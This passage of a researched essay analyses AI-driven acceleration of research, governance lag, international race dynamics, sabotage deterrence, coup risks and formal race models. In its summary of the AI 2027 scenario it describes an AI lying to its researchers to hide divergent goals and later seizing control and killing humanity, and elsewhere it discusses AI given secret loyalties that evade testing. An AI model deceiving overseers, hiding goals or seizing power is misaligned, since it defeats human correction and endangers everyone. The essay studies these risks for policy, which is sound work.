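A faster pace would more plausibly make crises more frequent. Suppose a government gives its full attention to one 13-day crisis a year. Crises then take up less than 4% of its time. If they come ten times as often, they take up 36%, some of them overlap, and a new one begins about every five weeks, before anyone has finished investigating the last. Even if no one has to decide anything in 20 minutes, institutions would lose much of the time in which they normally learn from their mistakes.

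### Decisions that are hard to take back

Rushed decisions matter more when governments can't correct the bad ones later, and MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a long list of "grand challenges" where they might not be able to. Some involve weapons, such as insect-sized attack drones. One for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, and defending against a swarm of drones currently costs much more than building one.

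If a country's laws gave every AI system a vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would gain most of the political power and could then vote against any repeal. A company or country that claimed resources in space first could turn a temporary lead in technology into a lasting material advantage.

These challenges differ a great deal in how soon they could arise and how permanent a mistake would be. A parliament can amend a bad law on who pays when an AI system causes damage, but nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that fast progress could also bring much better medicine and far higher incomes, and they count failing to secure those benefits among the possible mistakes. They don't claim that fast progress would be worse overall than slow progress.

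### The warning of September 2026

Chan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AI progress alone. Using estimates of r in three areas of AI research, they calculate that progress would reach ten times its present speed about 17 months after AI takes over all the research, if no other bottleneck appeared. In those 17 months, AI software would double in quality nine times, which would take more than three years at today's pace. The estimates are very uncertain, and for two of the three areas the range includes values at which progress would slow down instead. But if the central estimates are right, even a government that noticed the start immediately would have about 17 months to prepare, less than one two-year term of the US House of Representatives.

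Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare beforehand, and they end with a warning: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." One reason is that legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up. Another is that people who no longer do AI research lose the expertise to find and fix its faults.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that machine-learning researchers could now agree to refuse work at companies that cross certain lines, but would lose this influence once the companies no longer needed them. A professor interviewed by Field and colleagues expected self-improving AI to reduce companies' need for researchers, who would "become irrelevant."

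According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the company scientists and executives behind the September warning wrote in a personal capacity. One of them, Clark (2026), had already voiced the same worry in May in *Import AI 455*, where he called his forecast for 2028 a "reluctant view" and said he was not sure society was ready. These scientists and executives know a great deal about how AI research is going, but they have no special knowledge of how fast a parliament or a health agency can adapt, and their paper includes no measurements of it.

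Field and colleagues held 25 interviews in August and September 2025, in which 20 researchers ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. This suggests that the worry is common, even among some who doubt that an explosion will happen. In 17 interviews, the researchers raised what Field and colleagues call "adaptation lag", the fear that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it. In 18, they said that automated research would make other AI risks worse, while the concentration of power came up in only six.

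Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use, which would make it harder for governments to notice what was happening.

However, 16 of the interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth, though only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself. A researcher at a frontier company expected the change to be "much more gradual" than a sudden event. The counts also depend on one person's reading of the transcripts, since Field developed the categories alone. The interviewees were experts on AI, so their fear of adaptation lag is better evidence about how fast AI will advance than about how slowly institutions will respond.

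### Slow adoption as a brake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the main reason to doubt that a flood of new technology would follow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but still count as "normal" in their sense, and they reject treating AI as something like a separate species. If they are right, invention can be fast while adoption stays slow, because organisations have to change how they work before a new tool is of much use. American factories took about forty years after the first power stations to get most of the benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers consider even AI's role in AI research about as mundane as replacing paper with digital spreadsheets.

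Productivity growth is one way to test this view. By the autumn of 2026, the best AI systems could complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, but these abilities raise output only once organisations use them. Over the long run, US output per hour has grown by about 2% per year, which doubles it in about 35 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress to more than double average incomes, so for that progress to happen in a decade, incomes would have to grow by over 7% per year.

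The objection also draws the opposite conclusion from their point about slow institutions, because the same agencies that respond slowly to change can prevent it from arriving quickly. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, and an energy company can't open a nuclear power station without a licence. Where officials must approve a change, they partly set the pace at which they have to make decisions. A backlog of unapproved inventions would be harmful, especially to patients, but it would not be extreme instability.

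This protection works only against people who need permission. AI companies can use a new model in their own research the day they finish it, and Anthropic's rapid increase in AI-led research shows how quickly they do. A criminal can break into a hospital's computers without the hospital adopting anything, just as agents broke into Hugging Face without customers or a licence.

Dangers of this kind may not show up in productivity statistics at all. The atomic bombs of 1945 changed world politics without making the average worker more productive. So if growth stays near 2%, that will be good evidence that most of the economy is not changing nearly ten times as fast as usual, but only weak evidence that the same is true of hacking, weapons or AI research.

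### How much AI could speed up governments

Institutions, including the civil service, could use AI too, and any estimate of whether they could keep up should take this into account. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for AI systems that check facts, make forecasts and advise politicians. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted for a couple of months. Chan and colleagues also want governments to use AI in policymaking.

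How much this helps depends on what takes up the time. Suppose half of a procedure is analysis and the other half is consultation and waiting. If AI does the analysis ten times faster, the whole procedure still takes 55% as long as before. In the vaccine example, a 15-day notice period took up about half the wait, so even instant analysis would only have halved the wait. To move ten times faster, a government also has to shorten the waiting, which often has a purpose. Public notice, for example, gives people time to read a proposal and object.

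Institutions can act much faster in an emergency, but mostly by using what was prepared earlier. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine received US authorisation less than a year after scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus, while earlier vaccines had usually taken many years. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this episode to illustrate how slow institutions are, but it is also one of the best examples of institutions moving quickly. That speed was possible partly because Congress had created an emergency procedure long before, and because researchers had spent years developing the technology behind the vaccine.

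Officials could also save time by letting AI systems make the decisions, but this would give up some oversight, since an official who can't follow the reasoning before the deadline can only accept or reject it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some politicians to do the opposite and ignore good AI advice that they don't like, just as they now choose advisers for their loyalty. The two writers also said in March 2025 that British and American civil servants on sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available models. Training staff and changing the rules on secure access take time, so governments that want AI's help in a crisis have to start before it begins.

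### Which decisions can wait

If AI advice keeps getting better, postponing a decision is often sensible. Some people extend this reasoning to nearly every problem and argue that the only thing to work on now is alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. In their view, if AI far more capable than humans is misaligned, it will take over and other preparations will have been pointless, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems.

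MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They accept that if AI will soon transform drug discovery, there is less reason to spend heavily on searching for new drugs by hand. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which would probably arrive late in the intelligence explosion, when better advice is available.

But some problems will arrive before the AI that could help with them. AI could flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before anyone has built AI that can help manage the damage. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize power, and would then control the more capable systems that come later.

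Other decisions can't wait because the work, such as negotiating a treaty, takes years. A politician or chief executive who is in office when the explosion begins may also still be there when it ends. Early agreements can last a long time too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

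Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China would each rather have a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources than a 20% chance of having all of them. The average share is the same, but the gamble usually leaves them with nothing. Before either country has superintelligence, both could gain by promising to share. Afterwards, the winner has no reason to make such a promise. It would also have little reason to keep an earlier one, so the bargain may be impossible even beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making these commitments credible is very hard.

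Even putting off a decision can require an early agreement. Humanity could leave the question of who should own other star systems to wiser advisers later, but only if countries agree not to send out settlement probes in the meantime.

These exceptions make a stronger case than the idea of a whole society living through a century of change in ten years. That idea depends on fast adoption almost everywhere, which would be very different from how electricity spread. The danger is more convincing where a few people can act without permission but the response needs a law, a treaty or public consent. This is true of AI research, cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons, and in each case slow adoption by the wider economy gives little protection.

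Deciding early also has a drawback, because people know less at that point. A former frontier-company researcher told Field and colleagues that limits on AI could hinder useful work if governments set them too early and be useless if set too late. A forecaster in the same study said that the more concrete a limit is, the less closely it matches the danger people worry about.

One way to reduce this problem is to prepare a response now and agree on what would trigger it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a "trigger point" such as AI doing 50% of the work of machine-learning researchers. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from about 1% to 26% within months. That is a different measure, but it shows how little warning a trigger might give.

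## Whether a short lead would become decisive and tempt rivals to strike first

A trigger that gives little warning is more dangerous when the planned response is an attack. Some strategists expect governments to attack if a rival's AI starts to pull ahead, because even a short lead might become decisive. Chan and colleagues warn that the mere prospect of a decisive lead could provoke an international conflict. One can show with simple arithmetic how a small lead in AI could grow, but it is much harder to show that such a lead would give one country power over another, or that governments would fight to prevent it.

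### What acceleration does to a lead

Suppose two developers are improving their models at the same ordinary pace, and one is six months ahead. The leader then automates its research and begins to advance ten times faster. The follower needs another six months to reach the point where it can do the same, and by then it is five years of ordinary progress behind. The gap stays that size if both keep to the new pace.

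The gap in progress is therefore the lead in time multiplied by the acceleration factor. The table shows this gap for three leads and four factors. A factor of 2 is METR's estimate for Anthropic, and 10 is the speed-up Aschenbrenner expected. The other two come from AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, research runs 25 times faster with a "superhuman AI researcher" and 250 times faster with a "superintelligent" one.

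| Lead on the calendar | Gap at 2× | Gap at 10× | Gap at 25× | Gap at 250× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 6 months | 5 years |
| One month | 2 months | 10 months | 2 years | 21 years |
| Six months | 1 year | 5 years | 12.5 years | 125 years |

Nobody knows whether 125 years' worth of improvements exist to be found, so the last column mainly shows how quickly the numbers grow. The table also assumes a constant speed. If each improvement makes the next one come faster (r above 1), the gap in progress keeps widening even though the follower is never more than six months behind. If research slows down because ideas get harder to find, the gap narrows again even if the follower does nothing differently.

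### What closes the gap

A follower can also speed up before it reaches full automation. If AI tools have already doubled its pace, it reaches the leader's starting point in three months, and the gap is then two and a half years instead of five.

A rival can catch up faster by stealing a model. In AI 2027, Chinese spies copy the weights of the leading American model (the numbers that make up a trained model) in small pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. The theft is fictional, but AI 2027 also judges that no real American AI project was on track to be secure against such an operation by 2027. A stolen model goes out of date quickly, though. If progress is ten times faster than before, a month-old copy is as outdated as a ten-month-old copy used to be, so the thief has to keep stealing or do its own research.

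To stay level after stealing a rival's AI, a thief needs chips, which spies can't copy. Suppose the theft puts both sides level, but the thief has fewer chips and can speed up AI progress only fivefold while its rival speeds it up tenfold. After six months, the thief would again be behind, by the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at the normal pace. American policy on chip exports has been inconsistent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

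Methods spread more easily than weights or chips. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and spies can steal an idea without moving a huge file. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's assessment, which suggests it considers its methods worth hiding.

So far, followers have stayed fairly close to the leaders. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted in 2025 that one country could gain a decisive advantage, partly because the United States and China were probably only months apart. The gap was roughly the same in late 2026, when the best models with downloadable weights were Chinese and trailed the leading American models by some months. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a country with fully automated research could leap ahead anyway. They have a point, since the table shows how a gap of a few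 months could be multiplied. But that multiplication is a projection about a kind of research nobody has yet done, whereas the estimate of a few months comes from comparing existing models.

### Whether better AI would mean more power

Aschenbrenner thinks a country five years ahead in AI would be able to dominate another. A lead does not automatically have this effect, so Situational Awareness supports the claim with a comparison to nuclear weapons. One atomic bomb could do what had taken hundreds of bombers, and the hydrogen bomb, seven years later, was about a thousand times more powerful. He expects a similar jump from human-level AI to superintelligence, which he thinks would first solve robotics and speed up other sciences, then set off an industrial explosion, and probably bring "a decisive military advantage".

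The comparison also contains a counterexample, since the United States tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb about three years before the Soviet Union did, and that lead did not prove decisive.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the leader would gain more from developing and fielding new weapons quickly than from any single weapon. But a country far behind in AI may still have nuclear missiles, so a decisive lead would probably require neutralising them, either by finding every hidden submarine and mobile launcher or by building a nearly perfect missile shield. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), expects countermeasures to frustrate such attempts, even those designed by a superintelligence.

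In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, doubts that anyone would get a sudden advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in "a thousand incremental steps" and to be much better at some tasks than others. Scientists would still have to confirm discoveries and factories would still have to make things, so many advantages would take years to matter.

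Neither side has direct evidence, because no country has ever held such a lead. Formal models don't settle the matter either. RAND's model of the race, for example, takes the perceived benefits of getting there first as an assumption. Governments might act on the fear of a decisive lead even if Fearon and Mazarr are right about the technology.

### The race in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* traces that fear through a month-by-month scenario. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its coding and then most of its research. China, which is short of chips, gathers those it has at one huge protected site with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as a single top American company. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's model. The US president responds with cyberattacks on the leading Chinese AI company, but they do little damage because the company has cut its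 systems off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

Later, OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them, apparently to hide that its goals differ from theirs. China is only a few months behind. The people deciding whether to slow down would also lose a lot of power if they did.

In one ending they carry on. Partly because of the race, the government gives the AI ever wider roles in the military and policymaking. The AI has robots built until it no longer needs people, then kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the United States merges its leading projects, brings in outside researchers and switches to AI whose written reasoning people can check. This AI does what a small committee of company leaders and officials wants. China's AI, which is misaligned but weaker, accepts a deal that gives it resources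 in deep space.

The two countries don't go to war in either ending, although the writers believe that a race to superintelligence will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". They assume that the leader gains a decisive advantage by default, so everyone else has to stop it, bargain with it or give in. Their conclusion depends on that assumption.

A scenario like this can show that a chain of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. Most of the writers expected such AI to arrive later than 2027, with median estimates ranging from 2028 to 2035. They also thought the year's events could plausibly unfold five times slower or faster. At the slower pace, those events would take about five years, leaving far more time for spies, diplomats and rival engineers to act.

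### Peace through threatened sabotage

The best-known proposal for managing this danger is to deter states from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their projects. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power has two reasons to stop a rival from racing to superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of its AI, it gains overwhelming power, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. They therefore expect threatened states to sabotage the project, and argue that if every state knows this in advance, none will try.

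They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. States could escalate from spying to covert operations that spoil training runs, and then to physical attacks on data centres. The threat can keep the peace only if states share an idea of what counts as a dangerous project, can detect one, and can stop it without starting a wider war.

A rival's AI progress is difficult to detect because software, unlike missiles, can't be counted from a satellite. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* says that a government might miss the advance that lets its rival dominate, or might mistake normal work for a threat and attack for no reason.

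METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and its estimates of the company's acceleration still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A foreign intelligence service would need a more precise estimate and would have to make it without the company's cooperation, though it might steal documents that METR could not publish.

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to add agreed checks, such as ways to verify where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They admit that governments won't rush to accept these without a strong reason, and they expect the threat of sabotage to provide one. The threat would therefore have to work for some time while states had poor information, before the checks improved it.

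*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a threshold called an "intelligence recursion," in which AI does AI research entirely by itself. The definition is clear enough, but a rival might not want to wait until AI does all the research. At Anthropic, the share of research that AI leads rose to 26% within months, and a rival that saw such a rise might act early. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has objected that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years in most projections. Chan and colleagues estimate about 17 months from full automation to tenfold speed, which is closer to Hendrycks and Khoja's view.

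They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, whereas few people outside a company might know if it handed over the last part of its research to AI.

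Waiting for better evidence is also risky. If a rival is advancing at ten times the ordinary pace and a government's own developers are not, a month spent confirming a report widens the gap by nine months of progress at the ordinary pace. The government therefore has a reason to strike early on weak evidence, and its rival can infer this. Mazarr quotes an earlier essay in which he and two RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

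Researchers also disagree about whether sabotage would work. Mazarr and his colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, which makes the threat hard to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that large data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Delaying a country's AI industry may be feasible even if destroying it is impossible, and a delay matters more during an intelligence explosion than at other times. If a project is running at ten times the old pace, a two-month delay sets it back by 20 months of ordinary progress.

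Even effective sabotage might not deter a country from racing. The RAND critics point out that giving up a project loses a country about as much as having it sabotaged. If sabotage fails one time in five, the country has a 20% chance of success if it keeps racing and none if it stops. It therefore has to expect further losses from racing before it would stop. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that it would expect them, because it would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and other states could justify harsher measures if it ignored repeated warnings. But harsher measures also make it harder to keep the conflict limited. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes reducing this risk by having states explain their ladder of escalation beforehand and build data centres far from cities.

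Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses what made nuclear deterrence stable in the Cold War. Neither side could destroy the other's ability to hit back, so neither gained by attacking first. Under MAIM, peace depends on both sides being able and willing to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that their scheme relies on pre-emption but deny that this counts against it. They argue that the race itself creates the temptation to attack first, and that MAIM only gives it some order.

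This disagreement leads to opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting them in ways that look like a drastic escalation, because mutual vulnerability discourages a rush for dominance. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and defend them, and to promise not to attack China's, so that neither country has much to gain from a first strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making American AI more resilient rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. But resilience would not stop a reckless project in another country, which is the case that worries Hendrycks and Khoja most.

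### Would governments really go to war over AI?

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give reasons to doubt that rivals would strike first. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. At least in public, China doesn't seem to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and neither country has kept its AI work as secret as the early nuclear programmes. Mazarr also sees no sign that either government expects a sudden, decisive shift.

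This is evidence, but only about governments that have not yet seen an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think a state might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban Missile Crisis, especially if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself. If governments are calm now partly out of disbelief, the better monitoring that MAIM requires could remove that disbelief.

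War could also start less directly. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and an AI race would add to the existing dispute over the island. Because AI power is hard to measure, both sides might enter a crisis believing they could win. One side might not know, for example, that the other had already broken into its computer systems.

Rendall and colleagues add that the winner might lose control of its own AI, a danger that earlier arms races did not have. Aschenbrenner turned this danger into an argument for racing. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since the country in front could use part of its lead for safety work. But a six-month lead lets the leader pause for only six months before the follower catches up, however much more progress the leader has made. AI systems might do a lot of safety research in that time, but people would have only six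 months to check it. Rendall and colleagues also point out that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse American terms, and that the US government would choose to use its lead for safety.

A deal between rivals would remove the need to win first. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July essay that calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". That openness would let outsiders check how fast a project is moving. It would also reveal the leader's methods to rivals and shrink its lead, so followers have more reason to support the idea than the leader does.

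### A lead inside one country

The same arithmetic applies within a country, where the followers are the people and institutions without access to the newest models. If a company keeps its best model to itself for six months while research runs at ten times the old pace, courts, legislators and the public would be using AI that is five years behind, measured at the old pace. METR's assessment showed that internal models are already ahead of public ones. Whether that gap could help someone seize power is disputed.

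Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation people normally need to take over a state. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems did this work, coup leaders might not face such a refusal.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace people with AI that is loyal to him alone. Someone who helps build AI for the army or government could give it a secret loyalty that tests fail to find, and later copies could inherit that loyalty as AI takes over building AI. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Of the three, exclusive access depends most directly on a lead, and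 a faster explosion makes it worse. Secret loyalties would be a danger even if several companies were equally advanced.

In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, the committee that controls the superintelligence could use it to take permanent power, and things turn out well largely because its members choose not to. Responding to Aschenbrenner's fear of lasting totalitarian rule, Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also produce a dictator at home.

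Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, auditors to look for secret loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the most capable systems so that they can check one another. Sharing access this way conflicts with protecting the systems from foreign theft. In *AI 2027*, only the team that built the stolen model, the company's leaders and security staff, and a few dozen officials know what it can do. Wider access would make a coup harder, but it would also give a foreign intelligence service more people it could bribe, threaten or deceive.

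## What race models and an experiment show about when developers cut safety

The arguments about rivalry between countries rest on the assumption that a developer with a competitor close behind will take more risks. This leaves open how close the competitor has to be, whether knowing the competitor's position helps, and why anyone would keep racing towards a disaster that would hurt everyone. Several researchers have studied these questions with mathematical models, and two of them have paid people to play out a race in an experiment. Their answers differ, mostly because the models give competitors different ways to respond to each other.

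### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the simplest of these models in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a fixed capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

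A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values the other team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward that team. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can still win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It then compares two payoffs:

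- If it undercuts the leader, it wins and gets almost s − Δ, the chance that its own AI works.
- If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower gets s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of seeing a rival succeed.

Undercutting pays when s − Δ is larger than s(1 − e), which simplifies to e·s > Δ. The leader therefore can't afford a safety level above Δ/e, because the follower would overtake it with an even less safe AI. Up to that level, extra safety doesn't cost the leader its win, so it chooses

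s = Δ/e,

or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The leader cuts its precautions because of what the follower could do, even if the follower does nothing reckless. If the follower had already dropped all its precautions, the leader would have to cut its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead, however low the enmity.

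One unit of Δ is the ground a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If the leader is ahead by 0.3, the follower could gain more than three times the ground it needs to catch up by doing so. Whether a lead is comfortable therefore depends on how much time safety work takes as well as on how far behind the rival is.

### More teams, and more knowledge about them

Armstrong and colleagues modeled larger races by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. When μ is 1, the average gap in capability between the top two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Adding competitors therefore usually makes the race closer and the winner less careful.

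Safety also depends on what teams know. If they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each has to choose the safety level s that works best on average. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e·s. But with n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds x to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). The table compares this case with two others, using the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* with μ = 1.

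| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When enmity is low, the risk is also lower if teams know every team's capability than if they know only their own. The second comparison reverses when capability matters more. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the risk is 33% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and weak teams rarely win. With full information, two strong teams also take risks if their capabilities are close.

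Armstrong and colleagues thought that complete ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know much more, because they can test each other's released models. The paper's suggestions about enmity are easier to apply today. They include building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects, all of which would make losing less painful for a team.

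### When competitors can respond to each other

In this model, each team chooses its safety level once. Real developers train a new AI model every few months and can speed up or slow down after seeing what a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can, at any time, set their speed anywhere from a complete pause (0) to the maximum (1). Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Amodei called for pacing, or limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safeguards can catch up.

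Fudenberg and Koh's model has a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' maximum speed. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at the smaller rate β. The outcome depends on how dangerous a race would be, which they express as a single rate of disaster.

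| Rate of disaster in a race | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, with no lasting pacing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, with no permanent race |

The lower limit is what the firms gain by racing together. When both race, each advances faster than the safety threshold by 1 − g, so its profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and a danger smaller than that won't stop them. A firm that slows down alone loses more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it whether or not it slows down. Between the two limits, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race.

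In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1, and the rate of disaster is 0.9. A firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3448 if it keeps racing against a rival that always races, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up. The difference is less than 2%, but enough to keep the race going. If safety research were faster, with g at 0.9, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms would pace at a much lower rate of disaster.

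The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. But even purely selfish firms can keep each other pacing if each paces as long as the other does and races forever after any breach.

That threat works only if firms can see a breach. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider firms that keep new models secret for a fixed time before releasing them. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. METR's finding that Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its public ones is a bad sign for pacing.

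So knowledge about rivals makes this race safer, while it made the earlier one more dangerous. In the earlier model, teams choose only once, and a leader who knows a close rival's position can work out how much safety it has to give up. Fudenberg and Koh let firms keep adjusting, so a firm that can see its rival's progress can hold back without fearing that the rival is secretly pulling ahead. Their model is closer to how AI companies compete, so it gives better grounds for a policy on openness.

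People often describe a race like this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies the idea to the United States and China. According to RAND's summary, each country may rush because slowing down could give the other a decisive edge, but they could cooperate if they decided that the risks of rushing outweigh the benefits of being first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) finds that in a single-round game both countries choose to sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

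*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the comparison in its title. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that whether the comparison holds depends on the level of danger. At intermediate levels, a firm will want to pace if it expects its rival to pace for just as long, so the firms need good information about each other more than they need enforcement. At low levels, information doesn't help because both firms would rather race.

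### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work). Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely once one of them builds AGI. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

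Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Pachocki defends OpenAI's work on self-improvement with a similar argument. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm in this position may sincerely want regulation, because rules that bind everyone would let it spend more on safety without falling behind.

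In the model, more resources per firm always speed up development. They also make a catastrophe less likely when the market is below the critical size, because firms can do more safety work too, but more likely when it is above that size. A government that restricts chips without knowing whether the market is above or below the critical size could therefore increase the danger.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each motive contributes. He models three labs as they move from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Following a worked example by the AI Futures Project, he assumes that at full speed this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

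Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab would accept it. A racing lab would accept the delay only if it lowered the total hazard (the monthly danger of catastrophe, added up over the whole period) by at least 0.083, which Gan expresses as 8.3% a month. This figure has three parts.

| Reason to hurry | Hazard reduction needed, per month |
|---|---|
| Discounting: the lab prefers to have its profits sooner | 0.25% |
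| Shared hazard: the lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds | 0.50% |
| Contest: arriving earlier improves its odds of winning the commercial prize | 7.5% |

If one rule set the pace for all three labs, only the discounting would remain, because no lab could gain a head start and together the labs would take all the danger into account. They would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. They would put only 0.06% of their compute into making AI more capable. That work would still continue, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. By the end, 0.06% would be more computing power than a lab's entire stock at the beginning.

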